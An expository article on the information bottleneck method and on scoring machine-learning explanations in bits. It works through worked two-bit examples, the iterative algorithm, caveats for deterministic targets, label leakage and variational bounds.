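# The information bottleneck method and its use for measuring the quality of explanations in machine learning

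## The information bottleneck and the terms it uses

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarising one thing while keeping the information it carries about another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* for signals such as speech, text and protein sequences. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to explanations, meaning the heatmaps, highlighted words and written reasons that accompany a model's output and are meant to show what the output is based on.

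The method uses three variables. X is the input, such as a photograph or a film review. Y is the target to predict, such as the label "cat" or the verdict "positive". T is a summary of X, which may be an explanation for a person to read or a representation inside a network. A good T keeps the information in X that helps predict Y and drops the rest, with both amounts measured in bits.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

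Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave a formula for uncertainty. If a variable takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, because nobody is in doubt about it. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes to 0.47 bits: some doubt remains, though anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right. Papers that use natural logarithms report nats instead of bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

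Conditional entropy, H(B|A), is the uncertainty about B that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. Mutual information is the difference that A makes:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin out of sight and Ben calls out the result, getting it wrong at random one time in ten. His call reduces a listener's uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the call and the result is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if Ben were wrong half the time, and a full bit if he were always wrong, since the listener could reverse every call. Mutual information measures what an ideal listener could work out from a message, whatever its form. This is a limitation when the listener is a person reading an explanation, who may work out less.

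Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes from p with a code designed for q. It depends on the order of the two distributions. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a person believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the coin is fair and the person believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.74 bits. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the distributions are the same, and is infinite when q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p.

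The odds on the coin are even before Ben's call and nine to one after it, and the KL divergence of the new odds from the old is 0.53 bits. This figure has come up twice because mutual information is always an average of such divergences. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses this identity for a representation: I(X;T) is the average, over inputs x, of D_KL(p(t|x)‖p(t)). If every input gets much the same explanation, this average is close to zero.

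### The chain from target to input to explanation

The method assumes that T comes from X alone, so p(t|x,y) = p(t|x), which is usually written as the chain Y – X – T. Whoever makes the explanation may use the input and add randomness, but may not look at the target. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) put the same restriction on a network's internal representation, which cannot depend directly on the labels. Tishby and colleagues point out that the chain is not a hypothesis about how the data arose, because a person or program constructs T from X. If T were a hidden variable between input and target, the order would be Y – T – X.

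From the chain follows the data processing inequality:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

To see why, count the information that X and T together carry about Y, in two ways. It equals I(X;Y) plus whatever T adds for someone who already has X. It also equals I(T;Y) plus whatever X adds for someone who already has T, written I(X;Y|T). The chain makes the addition from T zero, which leaves

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

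and the last term cannot be negative.

In the coin example, Y is the toss, X is Ben's call, and T is the call as Cara repeats it, with her own error rate of one in ten. Cara's version matches the coin 82% of the time, since two mistakes cancel, and it carries 0.32 bits about the coin, compared with 0.53 for Ben's. Her version cannot carry more than 0.53 bits unless she sees the coin herself. So if a study reports an I(T;Y) larger than I(X;Y), either the estimate is wrong or the explainer had access to the answer. The same argument in reverse gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T), so an explanation cannot carry more bits about the target than about the input.

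### The problem as posed in 1999

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Tishby and colleagues wanted to quantify relevant information, and the nearest existing tool was rate-distortion theory, which deals with compression that loses some detail. It starts from a distortion measure d(x,t), which scores how bad it is to replace x with t. Given d and a limit on its average, the theory finds the smallest I(X;T) that meets the limit. Someone has to choose d beforehand, and that choice determines which features of the input count, so an arbitrary d selects features arbitrarily.

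Their main example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so speech can be compressed heavily without losing a word. But a distortion measure on sound waves would have to reflect which details of the sound matter to a listener. That depends on the auditory system and on the speech a person heard early in life, and nobody can write it down.

Tishby and colleagues instead named a second variable, Y. If Y is the transcript, the relevant part of the recording is whatever predicts the words. If Y is the speaker's identity, other features become relevant, and a good summary for one purpose may be useless for the other. The distortion measure then follows from the joint distribution of X and Y. When Tishby and colleagues solved for the best way to assign inputs to summaries, D_KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) appeared in place of d. This divergence measures how much worse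 the prediction of Y becomes when the summary t replaces the input x. Two inputs that give the same prediction can share a summary without losing any information about Y.

This only moves the arbitrary choice, because someone still has to pick Y. The 1999 paper also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, which is never the case for photographs or reviews.

### The objective and the two meanings of β

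The trade-off fits in one line. Over all ways of making T from X,

maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)

The first term is the relevance of the explanation, and I(X;T) is its complexity. An extra bit of information about the input is worth including only if it adds at least β bits about the target.

A die makes this concrete. Let X be the number rolled and Y whether it is odd or even, and set β at 0.5.

| What T reports | Complexity I(X;T) | Relevance I(T;Y) | Score at β = 0.5 |
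|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 2.58 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| Odd or even, and high (4–6) or low (1–3) | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Odd or even | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| High or low | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| The same word every time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Odd or even" scores highest for any β between 0 and 1. When β is 0, complexity has no penalty and the top three rows tie. When β is above 1, reporting nothing scores highest in every problem, because relevance never exceeds complexity.

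Papers differ in where they put β. The form above is from Alemi and colleagues, and a large β in it means heavy compression. Tishby and colleagues instead minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where β weights relevance and a large value means a detailed summary. As *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes, one β is the reciprocal of the other, so 0.001 in the first form is 1,000 in the second. Achille and Soatto minimise H(Y|T) + β I(X;T), which is equivalent to the first form because H(Y|T) is H(Y) − I(T;Y) and H(Y) is fixed. The first form is still used, for example in *InfoCons* (2025), which applies it to find interpretable concepts in point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that laser scanners produce.

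The problem can also be stated without β. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state it as finding the smallest I(X;T) that keeps I(T;Y) above a chosen threshold. They trace almost the same problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who had a different use for it. Varying the threshold, or β, gives the bottleneck curve, which shows the highest relevance attainable at each level of complexity. For small discrete problems, an iterative algorithm can search for points on this curve.

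Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, called both the linear trade-off, with its fixed rate per bit, and the value of β ad hoc. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy offer a partial answer from coding theory. Suppose an encoder sees only X, a noisy version of Y, and sends a compressed message to a decoder. The decoder replies with probabilities for Y and incurs a penalty of log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the true value. The bottleneck problem yields exactly the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average penalty below a given level. So the two quantities measure something real, but the result concerns long blocks of inputs coded together, whereas people usually read explanations one at a time. It also does not determine which point on the curve to choose.

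### Sufficient and minimal explanations

An explanation T is sufficient when it keeps all the information the input contains about the target, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). This is equivalent to I(X;Y|T) = 0 by the equation that gave the data processing inequality, so someone who has T learns nothing more about Y from X. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves the equivalence this way. A sufficient T is minimal when no other sufficient explanation has a lower I(X;T). In the die table, the top three rows are sufficient, and only "odd or even" is minimal.

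Achille and Soatto trace the surplus bits to nuisances, which they define as anything that affects the input but is independent of the target, such as the position of a cat in the frame when the label is "cat". For a sufficient T, the information about any nuisance is at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y). For the die, reporting the number leaves a surplus of 1.58 bits, all of it about which of the three odd or three even numbers came up. Removing the surplus makes T as insensitive to nuisances as a sufficient summary can be, without anyone having to list them. Sufficiency and minimality together are also used to test representations outside machine learning. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) applies them to neural codes, in a search for local brain circuits that keep what a task requires and little else of their inputs.

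A minimal sufficient explanation is not unique, however. Achille and Soatto note that any one-to-one recoding preserves all these properties. "Odd" and "even" could be replaced with "blip" and "blop", or with two long encrypted strings, without changing complexity or relevance. This is mostly harmless for a network's next layer, but a human reader would object that the new labels are harder to understand.

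Statisticians had the idea of a minimal sufficient statistic long before 1999, but its requirements are strict. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that outside the exponential families, a special class of distributions, the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the size of the sample. The bottleneck relaxes the idea by letting T be random and lose some relevance to reduce complexity. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) applied this relaxed version to the layers of trained networks and started a long dispute.

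### The link to theories of explanation

People generally want an explanation to be informative and short. Relevance seems to measure the first quality, but complexity corresponds only loosely to the second. Complexity measures how much the explanation varies with the input, not how long it takes to read, so a system that prints the same hundred-word paragraph for every input has a complexity of zero.

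There is a closer connection in the philosophy of science. In Carl Hempel's account of statistical explanation, an explanation must make the event highly probable. Salmon (1971) instead required an explanation to cite the statistically relevant factors, which are those that change the probability of the event. For example, whether a patient took an antibiotic is relevant to recovery from an infection, but the colour of the patient's shirt is not. Salmon's procedure divides a population by all the relevant factors until each cell is homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probabilities. The resulting division is called the statistical relevance basis.

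Shalizi and Crutchfield observed that the bottleneck should produce this partition in the limit where relevance takes absolute priority (β near 0 in the form above, infinite in the 1999 form). Two inputs then fall in the same cell exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y. They state that Salmon's basis is then the minimal sufficient partition of the inputs, which apparently nobody had proved, since Salmon was concerned with causation. Away from the limit the two differ, because the bottleneck will discard a relevant factor that takes too many bits to keep. Shalizi and Crutchfield recommend the bottleneck for lossy compression and prefer the exact partition for representing the causal structure of a process.

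Even the exact partition groups cases by what they predict, so a falling barometer counts as relevant to a coming storm although it does not cause the storm. Salmon later required causal processes as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats his statistical relevance and causal mechanical models separately. The bottleneck formalises the statistical relevance model.

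Explanations of machine-learning models use different things as T. A heatmap scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. Selected words are the part of a text that is supposed to be enough on its own to support the model's answer. A written reason is a passage of ordinary language, often from a language model, that gives grounds for an answer. Concept scores are numbers for properties with human names, such as "has a red beak", from which a model computes its final answer.

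## Choosing the variables and computing the trade-off exactly

Scoring an explanation in bits requires first choosing the input X, the target Y that the explanation should help predict, and the values the explanation T can take. The two mutual informations, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), are hard to compute when X is a photograph or a long text, but when X is only two bits, every probability fits in a small table and both can be computed exactly.

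### Five explanations of a two-bit input

Let X consist of two independent fair bits, A and B. The label Y equals A with probability 0.9 and the opposite of A otherwise, regardless of B. For example, X could represent a short film review, where A is whether its one adjective is kind or harsh, B is whether the reviewer posted it before or after noon, and Y is whether the reviewer recommends the film.

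A predicts Y exactly as well as Ben's call predicted the coin, so I(X;Y) is also 0.531 bits. The relevance of anything computed from X alone cannot exceed this value.

Of the five explanations, the first reports both bits, the second reports only A, and the third reports only B. The fourth, "noisy A", reports A but gets it wrong at random with probability 0.1. Its complexity is also 0.531 bits. Like Cara's version of the call, it matches the target 82% of the time, which gives a relevance of 0.320 bits. The fifth, "patchy A", shows the true value of A with probability 0.531 and is otherwise blank. A reader learns nothing from a blank, so the complexity is 0.531 bits, the same as for noisy A, and the relevance is 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.282 bits.

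| What T reports | Complexity I(X;T) | Relevance I(T;Y) | Relevance below the curve | Surplus complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2.000 | 0.531 | 0 | 1.000 |
| A | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.000 | 0 | 0.531 | 1.000 |
| Noisy A | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
| Patchy A | 0.531 | 0.282 | 0.038 | 0.068 |

The last two columns measure how far each explanation lies from the bottleneck curve.

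### Distance from the bottleneck curve

For this example there is a formula for the curve. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For a complexity of r bits, up to 1, find the error rate δ between 0 and ½ for which h(δ) = 1 − r. The highest attainable relevance is then

1 − h(0.1(1 − δ) + 0.9δ)

and an explanation that reports A with error rate δ attains it. The proof rests on an inequality that Wyner and Ziv published in 1973 under the name Mrs. Gerber's Lemma. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, uses it to show that random flipping is optimal at every complexity, and *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) derives the same boundary. Adding B to the input does not move the curve. Y depends on X only through A, so whatever T conveys about B adds to complexity and nothing to relevance.

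Noisy A therefore lies on the curve, and patchy A lies 0.038 bits below it. *A Class of Nonbinary Symmetric Information Bottleneck Problems* (2021) shows that blanking gives the lowest relevance of any explanation of A with the same complexity. So at 0.531 bits of complexity, the best and worst explanations of A differ in relevance by less than 0.04 bits, and an estimate of mutual information with a larger error could not distinguish them.

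We can measure the quality of an explanation by its distance from the curve. The vertical distance is the relevance that a better explanation of the same complexity would add, and the horizontal distance is the complexity that a better explanation of the same relevance would save. Above 1 bit the curve is flat at 0.531, so "both bits" loses no relevance but has one bit of surplus complexity, all of it about the time of posting. A study that reports only the vertical distance would miss that surplus.

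A score also has to include the position along the curve as well as the distance from it, because an empty explanation, with zero complexity and zero relevance, lies exactly on the curve. Neither quantity measures whether T is truthful. Guessing the label from noisy A is right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for patchy A, which explains the ranking. But noisy A misreports the adjective in one review out of ten, while patchy A is never wrong about it. Many readers would prefer an explanation that is sometimes missing to one that is sometimes false, and the objective has no term for that preference.

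*Three Conjectures on Binary Channels for the Doubly Symmetric Binary Source* (2026) proves three conjectures about this pair of variables, including one on a bottleneck that compresses X and Y separately. The paper includes a formalisation in the proof checker Lean.

### An algorithm for finding points on the curve

Most problems have no such formula. For discrete variables with a known joint distribution, Tishby and colleagues derived three equations that every optimal explanation satisfies. With β as the price of complexity, they are

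q(t|x) = q(t) exp(−D_KL[p(y|x)‖q(y|t)] / β) / Z(x)

q(t) = Σₓ p(x) q(t|x)

q(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x) q(t|x) / q(t)

Here p stands for the fixed probabilities of the problem and q for those that depend on the choice of explanation. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. The exponential requires the divergence to be in nats. If the divergence is in bits, a power of 2 replaces the exponential.

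The second and third equations follow from the rules of probability. Under the first, an input x should receive the value t often if t is common and predicts nearly the same Y as x does. A small β magnifies differences between predictions, so each input almost always receives the value that fits it best, while a large β spreads each input across several values.

Each equation needs the results of the others, so the algorithm alternates between them:

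1. Choose β and the number of values T can take, and start from some q(t|x).
2. Compute q(t) and q(y|t) from it.
3. Compute a new q(t|x) from the first equation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the two-bit example, inputs with the same A have the same p(y|x), so their rows in q(t|x) are identical after the first pass. At that point q(t|x) no longer depends on B, even though no one labelled B as irrelevant.

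Noisy A satisfies the equations when β is 0.552. This can be checked for an input with A = 1, whose label is 1 with probability 0.9. The probability that the label is 1 is 0.82 given t = 1 and 0.18 given t = 0. The divergences from 0.9 are 0.036 and 1.786 bits, a difference of 1.750 bits. Dividing by 0.552 gives 3.17, and 2 to the power 3.17 is 9. The input therefore gets the correct value nine times as often as the wrong one, which matches the 10% error rate used at the start of the calculation. If the algorithm starts from a faithful report of A, the error rate after successive passes is 4.0%, 6.1%, 7.4%, 8.2% and 8.8%, and it settles at 10%.

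Tishby and colleagues proved that the iteration converges, but not that it converges to the best solution. In the two-bit example, if T starts as a coin toss that ignores X, both of its values give 50–50 odds for the label, the first equation returns the same coin toss, and the algorithm stops immediately at any β. Agmon emphasises that satisfying the equations is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so it makes sense to run the algorithm from several starting points. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, warn that once the algorithm stops using a value of T, it never uses that value again. In their experiments, they gave T as many possible values as X.

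Agmon also offers a method that starts from one optimal solution, calculates how it moves as β changes, and follows it along the curve. On a version of the example with 30% label noise, the resulting curve looked identical to the exact one even with few steps, although the method loses accuracy where the solution changes form.

All these methods need the complete table of p(x,y). A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so the table would be too large to write down. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy say that solving the problem for complicated distributions seems impossible even numerically, and more so when only samples are available. The main exception among continuous variables is when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, which has an exact solution.

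### The price at which the best explanation is empty

At any smooth point on the curve, β equals the slope. Setting β to 0.552 therefore selects a point where relevance rises by 0.552 bits per additional bit of complexity. The solutions for the two-bit example are as follows.

| β | Error rate of the best report of A | Complexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 0.552 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
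| 0.60 | 19% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.64 or more | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The optimal explanation approaches a faithful report of A as β approaches 0, but no positive β gives exactly that report. At β = 0.552, a faithful report scores 0.531 − 0.552 = −0.021, an empty explanation scores 0, and a noisy report of A scores 0.027.

The best score at each β also sets an upper limit on relevance. At β = 0.552, no explanation scores above 0.027, so an explanation's relevance is at most 0.027 + 0.552 × its complexity. Each β gives a limit of this kind, which is a straight line in complexity, and *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) recovers the curve by taking the lowest line at each complexity.

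When β is above 0.64, which is (1 − 2 × 0.1)², the best explanation is empty. To see why, suppose T is almost a coin toss and matches A 51% of the time. Each pass of the algorithm multiplies the excess over 50% by about 0.64/β while the excess is small. The excess therefore shrinks toward zero if β is above 0.64, and otherwise grows until T carries real information, except at 0.64 itself, where the factor is about 1. When β is close to 0.64, the factor is almost 1, so the algorithm needs a great many passes. Agmon describes the same slowdown in other bottleneck problems near the points where a value of T gradually disappears.

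Every problem has a threshold of this kind. An explanation beats an empty one only if its relevance divided by its complexity exceeds β, so the threshold is the highest value this ratio can reach or approach. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) studies this threshold and connects it to older measures of how strongly two variables depend on each other. The ratio is never above 1, so the 1999 paper is wrong that the curves leave the origin with infinite slope.

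Wu and colleagues tested the threshold on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the zeros and ones, flipped 20% of the labels at random, and trained networks with a variational version of the bottleneck objective at many settings of β. Accuracy was no better than guessing when the weight on compression was above about 0.31 (3.25 in their convention, where β multiplies relevance), and rose sharply just below that value. The formula from the two-bit example would put the threshold at (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so the networks needed a somewhat lower weight than the theory suggests. Limited capacity may explain part of the gap, since networks with 128 units per hidden layer needed a lower weight than networks with 512 in the same series of experiments. A network that is too small cannot fully separate distinct classes, which has the same effect as noisier labels.

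They also found that the threshold depends mostly on what they call the conspicuous subset, a large group of typical inputs with a confidently predicted label that is rare elsewhere. When they looked for this subset among all ten digits, the method separated the easily recognised digits from the rest. An explanation computed with the weight on compression just under the threshold may therefore convey little more than whether the input belongs to the easiest group.

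### Counting the entropy of the explanation instead

Noisy A is on the curve because mutual information does not count random variation in T. Strouse and Schwab proposed counting it, by replacing I(X;T) with the entropy H(T). With the price on the compression term, their deterministic information bottleneck becomes

maximise I(T;Y) − β H(T)

Since H(T) equals I(X;T) + H(T|X), the objective now penalises randomness in the assignment, H(T|X), as much as information about the input. The first step of the algorithm therefore assigns each x to the single value t with the highest log q(t) − D_KL[p(y|x)‖q(y|t)]/β. The log q(t) term favours values that already have many inputs, which keeps the number of values in use small.

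In the two-bit example, noisy A has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a faithful report of A, but carries less information about the label. Patchy A has an entropy of 1.53 bits because the blanks are unpredictable. A faithful report of A scores better than both at every positive β. It is the best explanation until β reaches 0.531, above which the empty explanation is best. The variant gives results that are easier to read, but far fewer intermediate points.

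Strouse and Schwab compared the two methods on random distributions with 256 inputs and 32 target values. The solutions were nearly equally good when judged by mutual information, but the original method did much worse when judged by entropy. When complexity was weighted heavily, its T could have more entropy than the input, because it reduced I(X;T) to zero in a legitimate but odd way, by spreading every input evenly over all the values of T. The deterministic algorithm was also two to five times faster. For explanations, the choice depends on what the bits are supposed to represent. Picking among synonyms at random does not increase I(X;T), but it does increase H(T), as if the choice of synonym were content.

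### When the target is a function of the input

If Y is the output A of a model that reads the review, instead of the reviewer's recommendation, then Y is a deterministic function of X.

A faithful report of A now has a relevance of 1 bit. Noisy A and patchy A both have a relevance of 0.531 bits, equal to their complexity. Any other explanation that depends on X only through A also has relevance equal to its complexity. The curve becomes a straight line of slope 1 from the origin to the point (1, 1) and is flat from there on. The 0.038-bit gap between noisy A and patchy A has disappeared, and both are optimal.

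The trade-off parameter β also stops working, because no value of it singles out an explanation of, say, half a bit. On the straight part, the score is (1 − β) times the complexity. If β is between 0 and 1, the score is highest at the corner, where T contains all the information in A. If β is above 1, the empty explanation scores highest, and if β is exactly 1, every point on the line has the same score.

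Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved this for any discrete target that is a function of the input. They generalise the patchy A to a T that reveals Y with some probability and is otherwise constant, and vary the probability to reach every point on the line. They call these solutions uninteresting, since nobody would regard "the full answer, or nothing, at random" as a useful summary of an image. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When Y is a function of X, the random mixture achieves the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as the groupings one might hope for from a moderately compressed T, such as border collies with golden retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. The deterministic bottleneck excludes the random mixture, but it scores a group of border collies and teapots as highly as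 a group of two dog breeds, provided the categories are the same size.

For the problem with β, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the complexity:

maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)²

The penalty for an additional bit now rises with the number of bits already used, so different complexities no longer tie when the trade-off curve is a straight line. With the model output A as the target, the best complexity is 1/(2β) bits for any β above 0.5. This is half a bit when β is 1 and a quarter of a bit when β is 2.

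They tried both objectives on MNIST with all ten digits. T was the activity of two hidden units with added noise; without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer can be infinite. The original objective produced only three kinds of solution:

- no compression, with a complexity of about 11.5 bits
- one compact cluster per digit, with complexity and relevance both at about 3.3 bits
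- a single cluster that carried no information

The switch to a single cluster happened at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the predicted 1. They attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. The squared objective gave ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

The modified objective makes intermediate complexities reachable, but it does not make the results meaningful. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster, and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. In the two-bit example, noisy A and patchy A still tie under the squared objective, because it uses the same two numbers. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that identifying useful representations generally requires some further measure of quality. The modified objective has remained a standard recommendation. Kolchinsky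 (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, advises a squared or exponential penalty whenever the curve has straight sections.

A little noise in the target does not help much. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if Y is nearly a function of X, all the solutions for β between 0 and 1 lie close to the corner. In the two-bit example with 1% label noise instead of 10%, raising β from 0 to 0.9 lowers the best complexity only from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. The rest of the curve corresponds to β between 0.9 and about 0.96, so trying β in steps of 0.1 would miss most of it.

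### True label or model output as the target

The choice of target also changes which explanation is correct. For example, a second, faulty model might have learned to use the time of posting, so it outputs B.

| What T reports | Relevance to the true label | Relevance to a model that outputs A | Relevance to a model that outputs B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.531 | 1 | 0 |
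| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy A | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Patchy A | 0.282 | 0.531 | 0 |

B is the right explanation of the faulty model, but an auditor who used the true label as the target would give B a relevance of zero and prefer A, which played no part in the model's decision. Relevance measures how much the explanation reveals about the world when Y is the true label, and it measures fidelity, meaning how well the explanation lets someone predict what the model does, when Y is the model's output. The model's output is the better target for explaining why a model gave its answer, though a doctor looking for signs of a disease in a set of scans may well want the true label.

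The drawback of using the model's output as Y is that the curve is a straight line whenever Y is the model's single top answer. Most classifiers, however, first compute a probability for every class, and drawing Y at random according to those probabilities leaves some uncertainty. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a result that the curve has no straight sections if every label has a probability above zero for every input, which is usually true of a classifier's probabilities. If the model in the example gave A a probability of 0.9, the numbers would be the same as in the first table. But a very confident model is nearly deterministic, so the 1% case is a better guide to its curve.

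The true label can have the same problem. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that in most classification datasets each input occurs only once. Y is then a function of X within the dataset, however noisy the labelling was. The two-bit example has only four possible inputs, so each one recurs and the noise is visible. If every review carried a unique timestamp, the same calculation on the dataset would give an I(X;Y) of 1 bit instead of 0.531, because the timestamp would identify the review and therefore its label.

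### When the explainer has seen the label

All of these limits assume that T comes from X alone. If the explainer has access to the true label and passes it on as T, the relevance of T is 1 bit, which exceeds the ceiling of 0.531 bits, while its complexity is I(X;Y), or 0.531 bits. This T has the same complexity as noisy A and more than three times the relevance, so an evaluation that did not check for access to the label would rank it as the best explanation by a wide margin.

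Without the chain Y – X – T, the equation behind the data processing inequality acquires an extra term:

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) − I(X;Y|T)

The middle term, which the Markov chain assumption had set to zero, is the information T provides about the label beyond what the whole input provides. If T copies the label, this term is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known.

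A leak does not always push the relevance above its ceiling. If the explainer passes on the label with a 10% error rate, the relevance is 0.531 bits, which looks like a perfect explanation. The leak is still detectable because the complexity, 0.320 bits, is lower than the relevance. But if the explainer also reports B, the complexity rises to 1.32 bits while the relevance stays at 0.531. The point then lies on the flat part of the curve, where an explanation without a leak could also lie, so the leak can't be detected from these two numbers. The only reliable safeguard is to know what the explainer had access to. This matters especially for written reasons, since a language model that knows the answer can easily work it into the text.

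The explainer can see the model's prediction if it is a function of X, because the prediction then adds no information beyond X and the Markov chain still holds. If the target is a random draw from the model's probabilities, the explainer must not see the draw.

Even when the chain holds, an explainer can misuse the prediction. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines methods that rank the features of an input by importance. It proves that methods which ignore the class cannot make a subset of features perform better than the full set. Methods that start from the predicted class can leave out features that are evidence against it, and the paper constructs a case where this makes the predicted class look more likely than it is. A reader who ignores how the explainer selected the features becomes overconfident. I(T;Y) does not reflect this error because mutual information assumes an ideal reader,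 who would know how the features were selected and correct for it.

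## Replacing mutual information with computable bounds

The iterative algorithm fails for photographs and film reviews because the joint distribution of X and Y is unknown and too large to sum over. Alemi and colleagues note that an earlier proposal to apply the bottleneck to deep networks included no experiments because it relied on this algorithm.

The encoder p(t|x), which turns inputs into explanations, is usually available because someone designed it. The calculation also needs the overall distribution of explanations, p(t), and the distribution of the target given an explanation, p(y|t). The iterative algorithm gets both by summing over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues' method, the variational information bottleneck, avoids these sums by replacing p(t) with a reference distribution r(t), which the researcher chooses, and p(y|t) with a decoder q(y|t), usually a network trained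 to predict the target from the explanation. Any error from using r(t) can only make the complexity estimate too high, and any error from using q(y|t) can only make the relevance estimate too low.

### An upper bound on complexity

I(X;T) is the average of log [p(t|x)/p(t)]. Multiplying and dividing by r(t) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

log [p(t|x)/p(t)] = log [p(t|x)/r(t)] − log [p(t)/r(t)]

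The average of each part is a KL divergence. With Eₓ for the average over inputs,

I(X;T) = Eₓ D_KL(p(t|x)‖r(t)) − D_KL(p(t)‖r(t))

The last term contains the unknown p(t), but it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a quantity that is never below the true complexity:

I(X;T) ≤ Eₓ D_KL(p(t|x)‖r(t))

The dropped term is the gap, and it is zero only when r(t) equals p(t).

In the two-bit example, suppose T equals A, so that each value occurs half the time, and the reference distribution is (0.7, 0.3). The divergence is −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51 bits for one value of A and −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits for the other. The average is 1.13 bits, which is 0.13 bits above the true complexity of 1 bit. This gap equals the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.7, 0.3).

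This bound requires a known p(t|x), as Poole, Ozair and colleagues point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). This distribution is known for a network with added noise, but not for a person who writes explanations by hand. Fitting a model of p(t|x) to samples does not solve the problem, because the approximation can make the result lower than the true mutual information. *TOIB* (2026), a paper on compressed communication between devices, acknowledges that a related bound is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound once a network approximates the conditional distribution.

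### A lower bound on relevance

In terms of p(y|t), relevance is

I(T;Y) = H(Y) + E log p(y|t)

where E is the average over pairs of explanation and target. Replacing p(y|t) with the decoder gives

I(T;Y) = H(Y) + E log q(y|t) + E D_KL(p(y|t)‖q(y|t))

The last term is again unknown and never negative, so

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y|t)]

The average on the right is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. We can estimate it from labelled samples by generating an explanation from each input alone and recording the probability that the decoder gives to the actual label. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) briefly proves that the bound is exact only when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones.

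Suppose that T reports A and the decoder gives a probability of 0.8 to the label that A indicates, but the true probability is 0.9. The penalty is 0.32 bits nine times in ten and 2.32 bits one time in ten, which averages 0.52 bits. Since H(Y) is 1 bit, the estimated relevance is 0.48 bits, while the true value is 0.531 bits.

| Decoder's probability for the label that A indicates | Estimated relevance (bits) |
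|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.478 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 0.323 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 |

The explanation is the same in every row, and every decoder except the first would pick the same label and be right 90% of the time. The estimate drops almost to zero for the most confident decoder because each of its rare mistakes lowers the estimate so much. At a probability of 0.9999, the estimate would be −0.33 bits. A low estimate may therefore only mean that the decoder is weak or overconfident, even when its accuracy looks good.

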